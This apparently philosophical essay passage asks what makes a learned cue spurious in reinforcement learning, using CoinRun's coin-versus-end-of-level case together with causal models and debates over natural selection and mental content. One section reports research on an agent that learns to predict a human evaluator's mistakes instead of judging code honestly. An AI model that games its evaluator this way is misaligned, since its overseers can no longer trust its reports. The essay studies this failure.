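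The result of this test can also change after training. Suppose a company uses the agent in ordinary levels for a year, then releases an update that scatters the coins. The end of the level becomes a spurious cue on the day of the update, although the agent has not changed, and stops being one if the company withdraws the update. It would be odd to say that the agent had learned correctly until the update and incorrectly from then on.

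Arjovsky and colleagues' wording suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it refers to what we expect to happen rather than what happens. A correlation would be spurious if people had good reason, at the time of training, to expect it to fail, so an unforeseeable update would not make the training faulty in retrospect. But two engineers with different information may reasonably expect different things. Whether the correlation is spurious would then depend on whose expectations count, much as the intent criterion depends on whose intention counts.

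Many research agents are never deployed. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents played levels with displaced coins only because the researchers built those levels to separate the coin from the end of the level. If these test levels count as deployment, the researchers made the end of the level spurious by moving the coin. If they don't, the criterion doesn't apply to the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation. An engineer who expects a deployment but is unsure of its distribution can still calculate an expected loss. If there is a 40 per cent chance of the deployment in which 30 per cent of the coins are displaced, and no coins are displaced otherwise, the expected loss is $0.4\times1.5=0.6$ per level. This figure can help the engineer decide whether to retrain the agent, but it doesn't settle whether the end of the level is spurious.

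### All possible levels

One reply is that we should judge a feature across every possible level, not just the levels an agent meets. The end of the level would then be a spurious cue even if nobody ever moved the coin, because someone could move it. No software update could change this verdict, and it fits the common judgment about CoinRun.

The difficulty is deciding which levels are possible. Cobbe and colleagues report that, with enough training, their algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for "all CoinRun levels". They mean all the levels their generator can produce, and in those levels an agent that runs to the end does as well as one that seeks the coin. If we allow any level a programmer could write, then in some levels touching the coin will be fatal or bring no reward. The correlation between the coin and reward fails there too, so the coin would be as spurious as the end of the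 level.

A level with half the normal gravity is a harder case because it is neither ordinary nor absurd. If it belongs to the relevant set, the agent's knowledge of how far each jump carries the character rests on a spurious correlation. The same would be true of much else the agent knows, since a programmer could also reverse the controls or let the character fall through platforms. If the level does not belong to the set, someone has to explain why moving the coin is a fair change and halving gravity is not, given that neither change occurred in training and both take a few lines of code.

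Arjovsky and colleagues face the same problem. They want a predictor that works in all environments, observable or hypothetical, and mention environments in which someone switches off the Sun. They then allow only "valid" changes, which must leave the average value of the target unchanged given its direct causes. For CoinRun, this would mean keeping the rule that touching the coin produces reward and letting everything else vary. Of the coin and the end of the level, only the coin would pass this test. But the restriction assumes that we already know what causes the reward, and it still allows gravity to be halved, which changes how the character jumps but not the reward for touching the coin.

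Formal work on generalisation in reinforcement learning treats the boundary as part of the problem statement. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines such a problem as a choice of environment with a set of possible contexts (here, levels) and a choice of training and testing sets drawn from that set. The person who poses the problem makes these choices. An engineer can defend them by pointing to what customers might do or what the designer wants, but the phrase "all possible levels" does not specify them.

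### Minimax regret

Once someone has drawn the boundary, an engineer can train for every deployment inside it without knowing which one will occur. This is the aim of the method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied. In symbols, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, the shortfall in return described earlier, is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A minimax regret policy is one whose average regret is as small as possible under the worst distribution $\Lambda$ over the permitted levels:

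$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

In the simplified CoinRun example, the end-runner has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 5 in levels with displaced coins. An adversary who chooses the distribution would choose only levels with displaced coins, so the worst-case regret is 5 for the end-runner and 0 for the coin-seeker. It doesn't matter how rarely the generator displaces a coin, because the adversary can choose a rare level as often as a common one.

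The general theorem assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the minimax regret, which is the smallest possible worst-case regret, is zero. If training brings a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under the worst distribution, and therefore under any deployment distribution over the same levels. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every such distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when distinguishing levels are rare.

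The experiments came close to this ideal in some settings and fell well short in others. In the maze where the cheese usually lies in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of training levels, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. In the maze with the dish, at the lowest shares of distinguishing levels, ordinary training for 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

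The results depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret. The stronger estimator calculated the best possible return exactly, which is practical only in simple games. The weaker one used the highest return from any earlier attempt at the level. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, so this estimate was misleading. The adversary that could edit levels then did worse than ordinary training.

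Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that chose levels with low return instead of high regret. In the cheese maze, usually around 80 per cent of the levels it kept were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 per cent of those from the ordinary generator, and the agents failed to become competent even in ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem in principle, because the best possible return in an impossible level is zero, so every policy has zero regret there.

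The method favours the coin-seeker only if the permitted levels include some with displaced coins and the reward code is right in those levels. If the set contains only ordinary CoinRun levels, the end-runner has zero regret in all of them, so it is also a minimax regret policy.

Widening the set of levels can also make an agent perform worse. Suppose the set includes half gravity, and the network sees only the current frame, which looks the same under normal and half gravity. Success depends on one jump, which earns a reward of 10 if it is right, and the right jump under one gravity is fatal under the other. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing between the two jumps with equal probability, which gives an average regret of 5 under either gravity. If gravity is always normal in deployment, the agent loses on average half the reward it could have earned, because it was trained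 for levels it never meets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem for partly hidden levels allows for such a loss. The choice of which levels to include therefore affects how well an agent performs in ordinary levels, as well as which of its habits we call spurious.

### Verdicts on the four test cases

In CoinRun, the end of the level is a spurious cue if the agent will face levels where the coin has been moved and the reward still comes from touching it, but not if the agent will play only levels from the original generator. We can't apply this criterion without knowing where the agent will be deployed.

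The character can succeed by following either the finishing tape or the line as long as the tape hangs across the line. If the tape hangs elsewhere in deployment, which goal is spurious depends on how success is measured. Crossing the line is spurious if success means getting the sensor's reward, while the tape is spurious if success means crossing the line, as the designer wants.

An agent's reliance on normal gravity is not spurious if gravity stays normal in deployment. If gravity is halved, the learned link between a jump and a safe landing fails, so it is spurious under this criterion. Most people would say the agent lacked a skill, but the criterion can't distinguish a missing skill from a spurious correlation because it depends only on whether the correlation holds in deployment.

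The lamp is a spurious cue if, in deployment, some lamps stand away from the coins and the agent goes to them. If a lamp stands beside every coin, it is not spurious, even if the agent heads for the lamp and touches the coin only when it gets there.

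## Causal structure as the test

Under the deployment criterion, a software update that scatters the coins can make the end of the level a spurious cue. Such an update can't change the classification under the causal criterion, which depends on how the game produces reward. A feature belongs to the task if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the reward. The relevant features are things the agent can bring about, such as touching the coin or reaching the end. A feature that only accompanies reward is spurious, however reliably it does so.

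### Interventions

The criterion is based on the idea that a cause is something one could use to control its effect. A barometer predicts storms because falling atmospheric pressure both lowers its reading and makes storms more likely, but pushing the needle down would not cause a storm.

A proper intervention is "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that if an experimenter checks the pressure first and sets a barometer's needle to match, the needle will still predict storms without causing them. Similarly, patients may recover because receiving a pill encourages them, even though the drug in it does nothing.

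The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X=x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to the value $x$. In the philosopher James Woodward's definition, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or its probability while the other variables stay fixed. The definition is circular in one respect, since intervening on something is a way of causing it to change, but this does little harm in CoinRun, where anyone can read the code.

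Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, cites Herbert Simon's 1954 work for the usual causal view that a correlation is spurious if it arises without a direct causal explanation. For example, a barometer reading and a storm are correlated only because both depend on air pressure.

### The causal graph of CoinRun

A causal graph records which quantities in a system determine which others. In CoinRun, the length of the level, $L$, determines the coin's position, $C$, because the generator puts the coin at the end. The character's path and the coin's position determine whether the character touches the coin, and touching it pays 10. The path and the length determine whether the character arrives at the end, but the reward does not depend on that arrival. In symbols,

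$$C=L,\qquad R=10\,T$$

where $R$ is the reward and $T$ is 1 if the character touches the coin and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be 1 if the character arrives at the end and 0 otherwise. In training, $A$ and $T$ are always equal. Setting $T$ to 1 and $A$ to 0 would give a reward of 10, and the reverse would give nothing. Touching the coin is therefore a cause of the reward and arriving at the end is not.

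Making such a change in the game requires altering the level. Suppose a level is 100 steps long and the character always runs along the ground to step 100.

| Change to the level | Arrives at the end | Touches the coin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Coin moved to a high platform at step 50 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Coin removed | Yes | No | 0 |
| Level lengthened to 120 steps, coin moved with the end | No | No | 0 |
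| Level lengthened to 120 steps, coin kept at step 100 | No | Yes | 10 |

Moving or removing the coin separates it from the end of the level. Lengthening the level normally moves the coin along with the end, so a character that stops at step 100 misses both, and one that continues to step 120 reaches both. Lengthening separates them only if the experimenter also overrides the generator's rule for placing the coin.

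### Which variables and interventions count

The length of the level is a cause of the reward. Ordinarily, lengthening the level from 100 to 120 steps also moves the coin, so the same path earns a reward of 0 instead of 10. If the coin's position is fixed, the length makes no difference. But someone who described the game using only the path, the length and the reward, leaving out the coin, would classify the length as a direct cause.

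A more detailed description causes the opposite problem. Suppose the program sets a flag in memory when the character touches the coin, then pays the reward if the flag is set. If the flag is one of the variables and we hold it fixed, touching the coin doesn't affect the reward. Read strictly, the criterion then implies that the task is to set the flag. To avoid this conclusion, we have to decide that the description should include coins and walls but not memory flags, and the graph gives no basis for that choice.

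The answer also depends on which interventions are available. Someone who could change only the length of the generated levels could never separate the coin from the end of the level. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, propose defining causal relations by first listing a set of elementary actions, each of which changes only one mechanism. In one of their examples, a measuring device displays a quantity perfectly. No one can tell from observation alone whether the quantity or the reading influences a third variable, and the difference matters only if some action can separate the two.

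Some features can't be separated by any action. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can change one without changing another. In CoinRun, the character's distance from the start and its distance from the end add up to the length of the level. In a level of fixed length, no intervention could show whether a reward was for getting far from the start or for getting close to the end.

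*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) likewise explicitly includes the set of admissible interventions in the problem. Woodward's account is more permissive, because it doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. On this account, there is a causal fact about the sealed generator, and its owner just doesn't know it.

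### Invariance and informativeness

Language researchers disagree about whether to define spurious features causally or statistically. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the statistical side in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task requiring real understanding of language, no single feature should carry information about the right answer by itself. The word "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They therefore class every correlation between a single word and the answer as spurious.

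They also model how such correlations get into data. Suppose a word should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the people writing examples discard a share $r$ of the negative ones that contain it. The probability that a review with the word is positive is then $1/(2-r)$. If the writers discard half, it rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, and collecting more examples from the same people does not lower it.

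Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a causal alternative. Let $Z$ be some aspect of the input that should not matter, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and let $X(z)$ be the review as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. A program that judges sentiment should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

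Eisenstein shows that a feature can be informative about a label without affecting it, and can affect the label without being informative by itself. Suppose 90 per cent of pizza reviews are positive and 90 per cent of sushi reviews are negative. The dish is then informative about sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change the reviewer's sentiment. Now suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Neither the verb nor the adjective is informative by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

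Reaching the end of a CoinRun level is like the word "pizza", since it predicts the reward perfectly but does not affect it. Touching the coin predicts the reward equally well, so a rule against informative features would reject both and could not be a general test of what belongs to a task. Gardner and colleagues propose this rule only for language, where meaning depends on combinations of words.

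Counterfactual invariance can distinguish the coin from the end of the level, but only after someone has chosen $Z$, the feature that should not affect the model's output. Veitch and colleagues say that analysts must judge for their own purposes whether a dependence is spurious, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that neither principle holds for some features that researchers call spurious, because the right answer partly depends on them.

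Checking for invariance is also difficult, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must produce. In some causal structures, its predictions must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. If this check were applied to ordinary CoinRun levels, with reward as the label and arrival at the end as $Z$, every predictor would pass. The character is at the end exactly when it receives the reward, so $Z$ does not vary among examples with the same label.

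### What an agent can find out by acting

Recordings of ordinary play fit both $R=10\,T$ and $R=10\,A$, so they can't show which is right. This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost all causal models, some questions about interventions can't be answered from observations alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the theorem with two models of a decision process that produce the same observations but respond differently to interventions.

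A reinforcement learning agent's actions are interventions on its character's path. The agent can learn that waiting just short of the coin brings no reward, and that jumping over monsters doesn't either. Such experiments rule out many explanations of the reward, but the agent can't move the coin. It always reaches the coin and the end of the level together, so it can't test them separately.

This limit comes from the layout of the levels. If the coin floated above the last stretch of ground, the agent could run under it to the wall and learn that reaching the wall gives no reward.

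The person running an experiment can intervene in ways the agent cannot. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the experimenter's control over a system's starting state to decide which features a learner should ignore when it imitates an expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert's actions. The level-editing adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested intervened in the same way.

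An agent could also learn how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents trained only on recorded data could learn strategies for discovering causes and use them once they could act. Such an agent might test a displaced coin by touching it in one attempt and running past it in the next. It would need to receive rewards in those levels and adjust its behaviour to them, but the standard CoinRun test allows no further learning.

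### Causal confusion in imitation

The best-known experiments on mistaken causes in trained agents concern imitation, in which a network learns to predict what an expert would do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. Its predictions fit the recordings well, but it drives badly. A second network, trained with the dashboard hidden, brakes for pedestrians and drives well.

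De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control tasks and video games by showing the learner the expert's previous action. In Pong, this helped the network predict the expert's actions in new recordings, but the network scored lower when it played the game itself.

The driving network's mistake shows up sooner than the CoinRun agent's. A network that brakes only when the brake light is already on will never turn the light on, so the correlation between the light and braking breaks as soon as the network drives the car. An agent that runs to the end of ordinary CoinRun levels finds a coin there every time. Its own behaviour never breaks the correlation, so someone has to change the levels to expose the mistake.

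To find the right causes, de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any subset of the available features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, each a hypothesis about which features influence the expert. The researchers choose among these hypotheses either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses predict different actions, or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards.

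With only the coin and the end as features, there would be four hypotheses. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "coin only" and "end only" lead to the same actions and rewards, so neither method could separate them without a level where they differ. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human experts look to steer a learner away from irrelevant features. In CoinRun, a player might look at the coin more than the wall, which would give the learner information that the rewards do not contain.

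### Causal models in robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies whether an agent that performs well however its environment changes must have learned what causes its reward. The agent knows how the environment has changed and chooses a policy accordingly. The changes are interventions, such as moving an object, or random mixtures of interventions. The paper proves that if the agent chooses the best policy after every such change, then in almost all cases its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its reward.

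The proof relies on finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden coin is on the left or right. The coin is normally on the left with probability $q$. An experimenter moves it to the right with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone, so the coin is now on the left with probability $(1-p)q$. An optimal agent switches its guess from left to right when this probability falls below one half. If it switches at $p=0.375$, the experimenter can infer from the agent's guesses alone that $q=0.5/0.625=0.8$.

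Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent that falls slightly short of the best policy must have learned a roughly correct causal model. When the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change. The follow-up *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities, such as coping with new environments or new tasks, require different degrees of causal knowledge.

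These theorems do not apply directly to CoinRun because they assume that the agent's decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines its reward. A CoinRun agent earns its reward by moving the character. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a 2025 extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

A more important limitation, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, is that the theorems take the reward function as given. An agent that could reach the end of any level, however someone altered it, would be robust with respect to $R_{\rm end}$. The reasoning behind the theorem suggests that this agent would need to know about platforms, monsters and gravity, which all affect whether the character reaches the end. It would not need to know where the coin is, because the coin does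 not affect $R_{\rm end}$. An agent can therefore understand the causes of its success very well and still ignore the coin, which is consistent with the suggestion by Trinh and colleagues that the end-runner's network does not represent the coin.

Richens and Everitt also state that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Training on ordinary CoinRun levels therefore cannot guarantee robustness to displaced coins, because it produces the same network whether the reward is $R_{\rm coin}$ or $R_{\rm end}$.

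### What the code rewards and what it was written to reward

The finishing tape is the most serious problem for the causal criterion. The place where the character earns the reward moves if the designer moves only the tape, but not if she moves only the line. The criterion therefore treats breaking the tape as the task and crossing the line as incidental, which is the opposite of what she wanted. A causal test shows what the reward code responds to, which may differ from what she meant it to reward.

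The same problem arises whenever someone judges an agent's work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an agent that learns to say whether code is correct, with a human engineer checking its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two lead to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

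The reward in this example depends directly on the engineer's conclusion, so by the causal criterion, predicting the engineer is the task, and the correctness of the code matters only when it influences that conclusion. Yet the paper treats an agent that predicts the engineer as a failure, because the agent's developers want honest answers. It also proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and an agent can learn to predict them, every agent that earns the most reward under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. By the causal criterion, each of these agents would have learned its task perfectly.

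Langosco and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen reward from goal misgeneralisation, and a defender of the causal criterion can reply that it applies only to the second. This position is consistent, but "part of the task" then means only "what the code rewards". A designer could know that her agent has mastered the task in this sense and still not know whether it will do what she wants.

Another reply is to replace the reward in the graph with whether the designer gets what she wants. Crossing the line then affects the outcome, but breaking the tape does not. This gives the right answer about the tape, but someone has to find out what the designer wants before drawing the graph, so the test is the intent criterion applied through interventions.

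### Verdicts on the four test cases

In CoinRun, touching the coin is part of the task and reaching the end of the level is incidental. This would be true even if nobody ever moved the coin and the designers had never said what they wanted. But it assumes a description of the game in which the coin and the end of the level are separate variables and someone could move one without the other.

Under the causal criterion, breaking the finishing tape is part of the task and crossing the line is incidental. The coin and the tape have the same causal role, so the criterion gives the same result for both, even though the two designers want different things.

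Gravity affects the reward by changing where each jump takes the character. It makes no further difference once we hold fixed whether the character touches the coin, so it is not part of the goal. But it is a real cause of success, so it is not a spurious cue either. If someone halves gravity and the character overshoots the platforms, the agent has an inaccurate model of a real cause. The causal criterion can distinguish this missing skill from reliance on a spurious cue, which the deployment criterion could not.

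Touching the lamp has no effect on the reward, so the lamp is incidental even if every coin the agent ever meets has one beside it. An agent that uses the lamp to find the coin relies on a correlation that the generator creates by placing them together. Under the criterion, that correlation is also spurious, although the agent may lose nothing by using it.

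## The same question about evolved traits

Every heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise, so in a population where only some organisms had hearts, the two traits would have spread together. Biologists nevertheless say that hearts evolved because they pump. They can't appeal to a designer's intention or look up the answer in a program. If they are right, causal structure alone can sometimes distinguish two features that always occur together.

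### Selection of and selection for

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) repeats a definition from his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having that trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait do better, whatever the reason. Organisms with hearts that pump and thump did better than organisms without hearts, so there was selection of both traits, but there was selection for pumping only, because thumping didn't cause the success. Geneticists use the same distinction when a harmless or even harmful gene spreads because it lies next to a useful one on a chromosome.

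Sober's illustration is a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. The cylinder holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When a child shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because size determines which balls fit through the holes.

The way the toy works justifies this verdict. A ball passes through a hole if it is small enough, and nothing in the toy responds to colour. A large green ball would therefore stay at the top and a small red one would fall, although the toy contains no such balls. Someone who saw only the sorted balls could not tell that the toy sorts by size rather than colour, because a toy with a scanner that opened a trapdoor for anything green would sort the same balls in the same way.

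In CoinRun, the reward code plays the role of the discs. If the code contains $R_{\rm coin}$, the agent was rewarded for touching the coin, and reaching the end only coincided with that. The same conclusion applies even though the coin and the end always occur together in training, because size and colour always occur together in the toy too.

However, the verdict concerns what produced the reward, while training acts on tendencies in the network, such as moving right. In ordinary levels, moving right takes the character to the coin, so it helps cause the reward. If we treat training as a kind of selection, then it selected for moving right. That tendency was not a by-product like the thumping of a heart, even though reaching the end of the level earned nothing in itself.

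### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Sober reconstructs their argument for two traits, T and T*, that always occur together in a population:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain statements about hypothetical cases must be true, for example that T would spread and T* would not if the two came apart.
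2. If those statements are true, either natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

It follows that there is never selection for T but not for T*.

An earlier paper explains the second premise with a wowho breeds zinnias to sell at market. Suppose the zinnias that sell for the most all have elaborate roots. She is still selecting for market value, not for roots, because she wants money. Her intention also determines what she would do if customers came to prefer short roots. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that natural selection has no intentions, so only a law could determine what would be selected in such hypothetical cases.

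Fodor argues that no general law, even one that allows for exceptions, ranks traits such as color and size, because their value depends too much on circumstances. Being green may help an animal on a green background, but camouflage that hides it from predators may also hide it from mates. Being large is sometimes an advantage and sometimes a handicap.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that there is a fact about which of two co-occurring traits causes reproductive success. Someone made tipsy by whisky with ice, they say, can find the cause by trying each alone. But they deny that natural selection, as Darwinists understand it, can distinguish the trait that causes success from the one that accompanies it. Fodor later said that the book does not rule out selection for only one of two such traits, and that its main thesis is that there can be no theory of selection for traits. Sober thinks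 this account does not match the text.

Sober's main reply is that their concession undermines their own argument. By his definition, selection for pumping means that pumping caused greater reproductive success. Anyone who accepts that pumping had this effect and thumping did not has already accepted that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. No further mechanism is needed to distinguish them. Biologists can also find out which trait matters in much the same way as the drinker does. They could muffle a heart while letting it pump, or take two genes that always occur together and disable first one, then the other.

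He also disputes the fourth premise. There are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the position and mass of the Sun, the Moon and everything else. Evolutionary biology has similarly general models, such as Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring and females average three. If mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will tend to have more grandchildren. A surplus of males therefore leads to selection for producing daughters, in hypothetical populations as well as real ones.

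One could object that Fisher's result is mathematics rather than a law of nature. Sober answers that it supports statements about hypothetical cases either way. So either mathematical results count as laws and the fourth premise is false, or something other than a law can support such statements and the second premise is false.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raise a different difficulty for the toy. A cook who sieves flour wants the smallest particles, and a prospector who pans for gold wants the largest, so what a sieve selects for depends on the user's purpose. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as winning, but the toy sorts by size and not by colour under either stipulation. In evolution nobody needs to stipulate what counts as winning, because there is selection for traits that improve survival and reproduction.

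In CoinRun, the code likewise determines which event triggers the reward. But whether that event counts as success is more like choosing between the top and the bottom of the toy.

### What the frog's eye detects

Sober's reply works for hearts because thumping doesn't help keep the animal alive. It works less well when both features contribute to success, as a frog's response to flies shows. When something small and dark moves across a frog's visual field, an inner state triggers a snap of the tongue. The thing is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Philosophers disagree about whether the state's content is a fly, food or just a small dark moving thing, and the answer determines whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet.

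If the state indicated whatever causes it, it would indicate "fly or pellet", since pellets cause it too, and it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories that avoid this result by appealing to biological function. On the usual account, a part's function is what its ancestors did that led selection to favour them. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, an inner state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so on a particular occasion.

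Evolutionary history rules out "fly or pellet", because there were no pellets when the frog's visual system evolved, so catching them never fed the frog's ancestors. Artiga makes the same point about dragonflies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. Artiga adds that excluding such artificial combinations is a general problem, related to Goodman's riddle, and that theories of content need not solve it on their own.

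Flies, food and small dark moving things are harder to separate. Ancestral frogs responded to small dark moving things, which let them catch flies, which gave them food. Every step helped cause the frogs' success. Karen Neander, a philosopher of biology, gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope move to higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. There was selection for all of these effects, so the distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" does not identify one of them as the function.

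The frog therefore differs from a CoinRun agent, for which a distinguishing level can show whether the code contains $R_{\rm coin}$ or $R_{\rm end}$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem with the frog would remain even if many small dark moving things in its past had been inedible. No number of inedible pellets in its past would settle what the frog's inner state indicates, because the frog got food by detecting small dark things.

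### Three answers about the pellet

According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the content of a state depends on the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the visual state to aim the tongue, and in the past the system did its job only when there was food where the tongue landed. On her view, the state therefore indicates food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake even if its eyes and brain are working perfectly.

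It is hard to know which conditions to leave out of the content. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. If the content includes everything that success required, the frog's state seems to indicate something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Neander similarly objects that, on this view, male hoverflies would be mistaken whenever they chased an infertile female. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, finds that a later attempt to limit the content to flying insects has the same problem, because it doesn't explain why the content is not "flying insects that aren't poisonous".

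Neander argues that the state indicates something small, dark and moving. Selection can favour a response only if the animal is capable of it, and the frog's visual system can't detect nutrition. Her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, applies the same reasoning to toads. According to the review *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental*, one of the book's principles is that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents. On this view, the frog represents the pellet correctly, and snapping at it is bad luck. A frog with brain damage that snapped at an experimenter's hand would be misrepresenting the hand.

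Neander thinks it strange to attribute an error to a visual system that is working as it always has. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she explains that they rely on learning and inference, while the frog's response is presumably innate. Her critics reply that the visual system also responds to the pattern of light on the retina, so her theory risks implying that the frog represents this pattern instead of anything in the pond. She answers that the system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way around. Bergman reports that several philosophers doubt this solves the problem.

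Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His example was marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, guiding them down to the safe sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have misrepresented where the safe sediment is if their function is to indicate it, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded in 1986 that the function was indeterminate, so the case is not a clear example of error.

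Dretske proposed that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing has states with determinate content. On this view, if the frog's response is fixed, there is no definite answer about the pellet. He later dropped this requirement for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour. As Stich summarises the account, an inner state comes, through learning, to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition becomes its function.

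This account is the closest to reinforcement learning, but it does not help decide whether the coin is part of the task or a spurious cue. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if, given the background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. In ordinary CoinRun levels, any state that reliably indicates the end of the level also indicates a coin, so training could have recruited it for indicating either one.

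Millikan and Neander disagree even about what a correct theory should predict, and Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the frog's state has no single content for a theory to capture. He compares the state to a vague word, which can be meaningful without sharp boundaries. Artiga objects that the same reasoning would probably leave many human brain states without determinate content, although cognitive scientists seem to attribute definite contents to them.

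Bergman's position seems reasonable for the frog. All sides can agree that the visual system responded as it normally does and that the snap brought no food. The remaining question is whether to classify the state by what triggers it or by what made the response useful, and each classification explains something the other doesn't.

### A closer comparison with the end-runner

The philosopher Paul Pietroski's thought experiment about the kimu, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resembles CoinRun more closely than the frog does. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

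On Millikan's theory, the inner state indicates a place with no snorf, because the absence of snorf is what made climbing the hill useful. Pietroski finds this implausible, because the kimu would eagerly walk towards a red flag planted among the snorf and might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them. Neander's theory implies that the state indicates red.

The end-runner resembles the kimu in that running right was useful in training only because it led to the coin. An approach like Millikan's would describe the agent's behaviour by the condition that made it successful, which was a coin at the end of the run. Neander's principle would limit the description to features the network can detect. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the network does not represent the coin, training cannot have favoured a response to coins, because the network never had one.

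The comparison is limited because Millikan and Neander are explaining what inner states represent, and a network that moves right almost regardless of what it sees may not represent the coin or the end of the level. Their theories also don't directly determine which goal an agent has.

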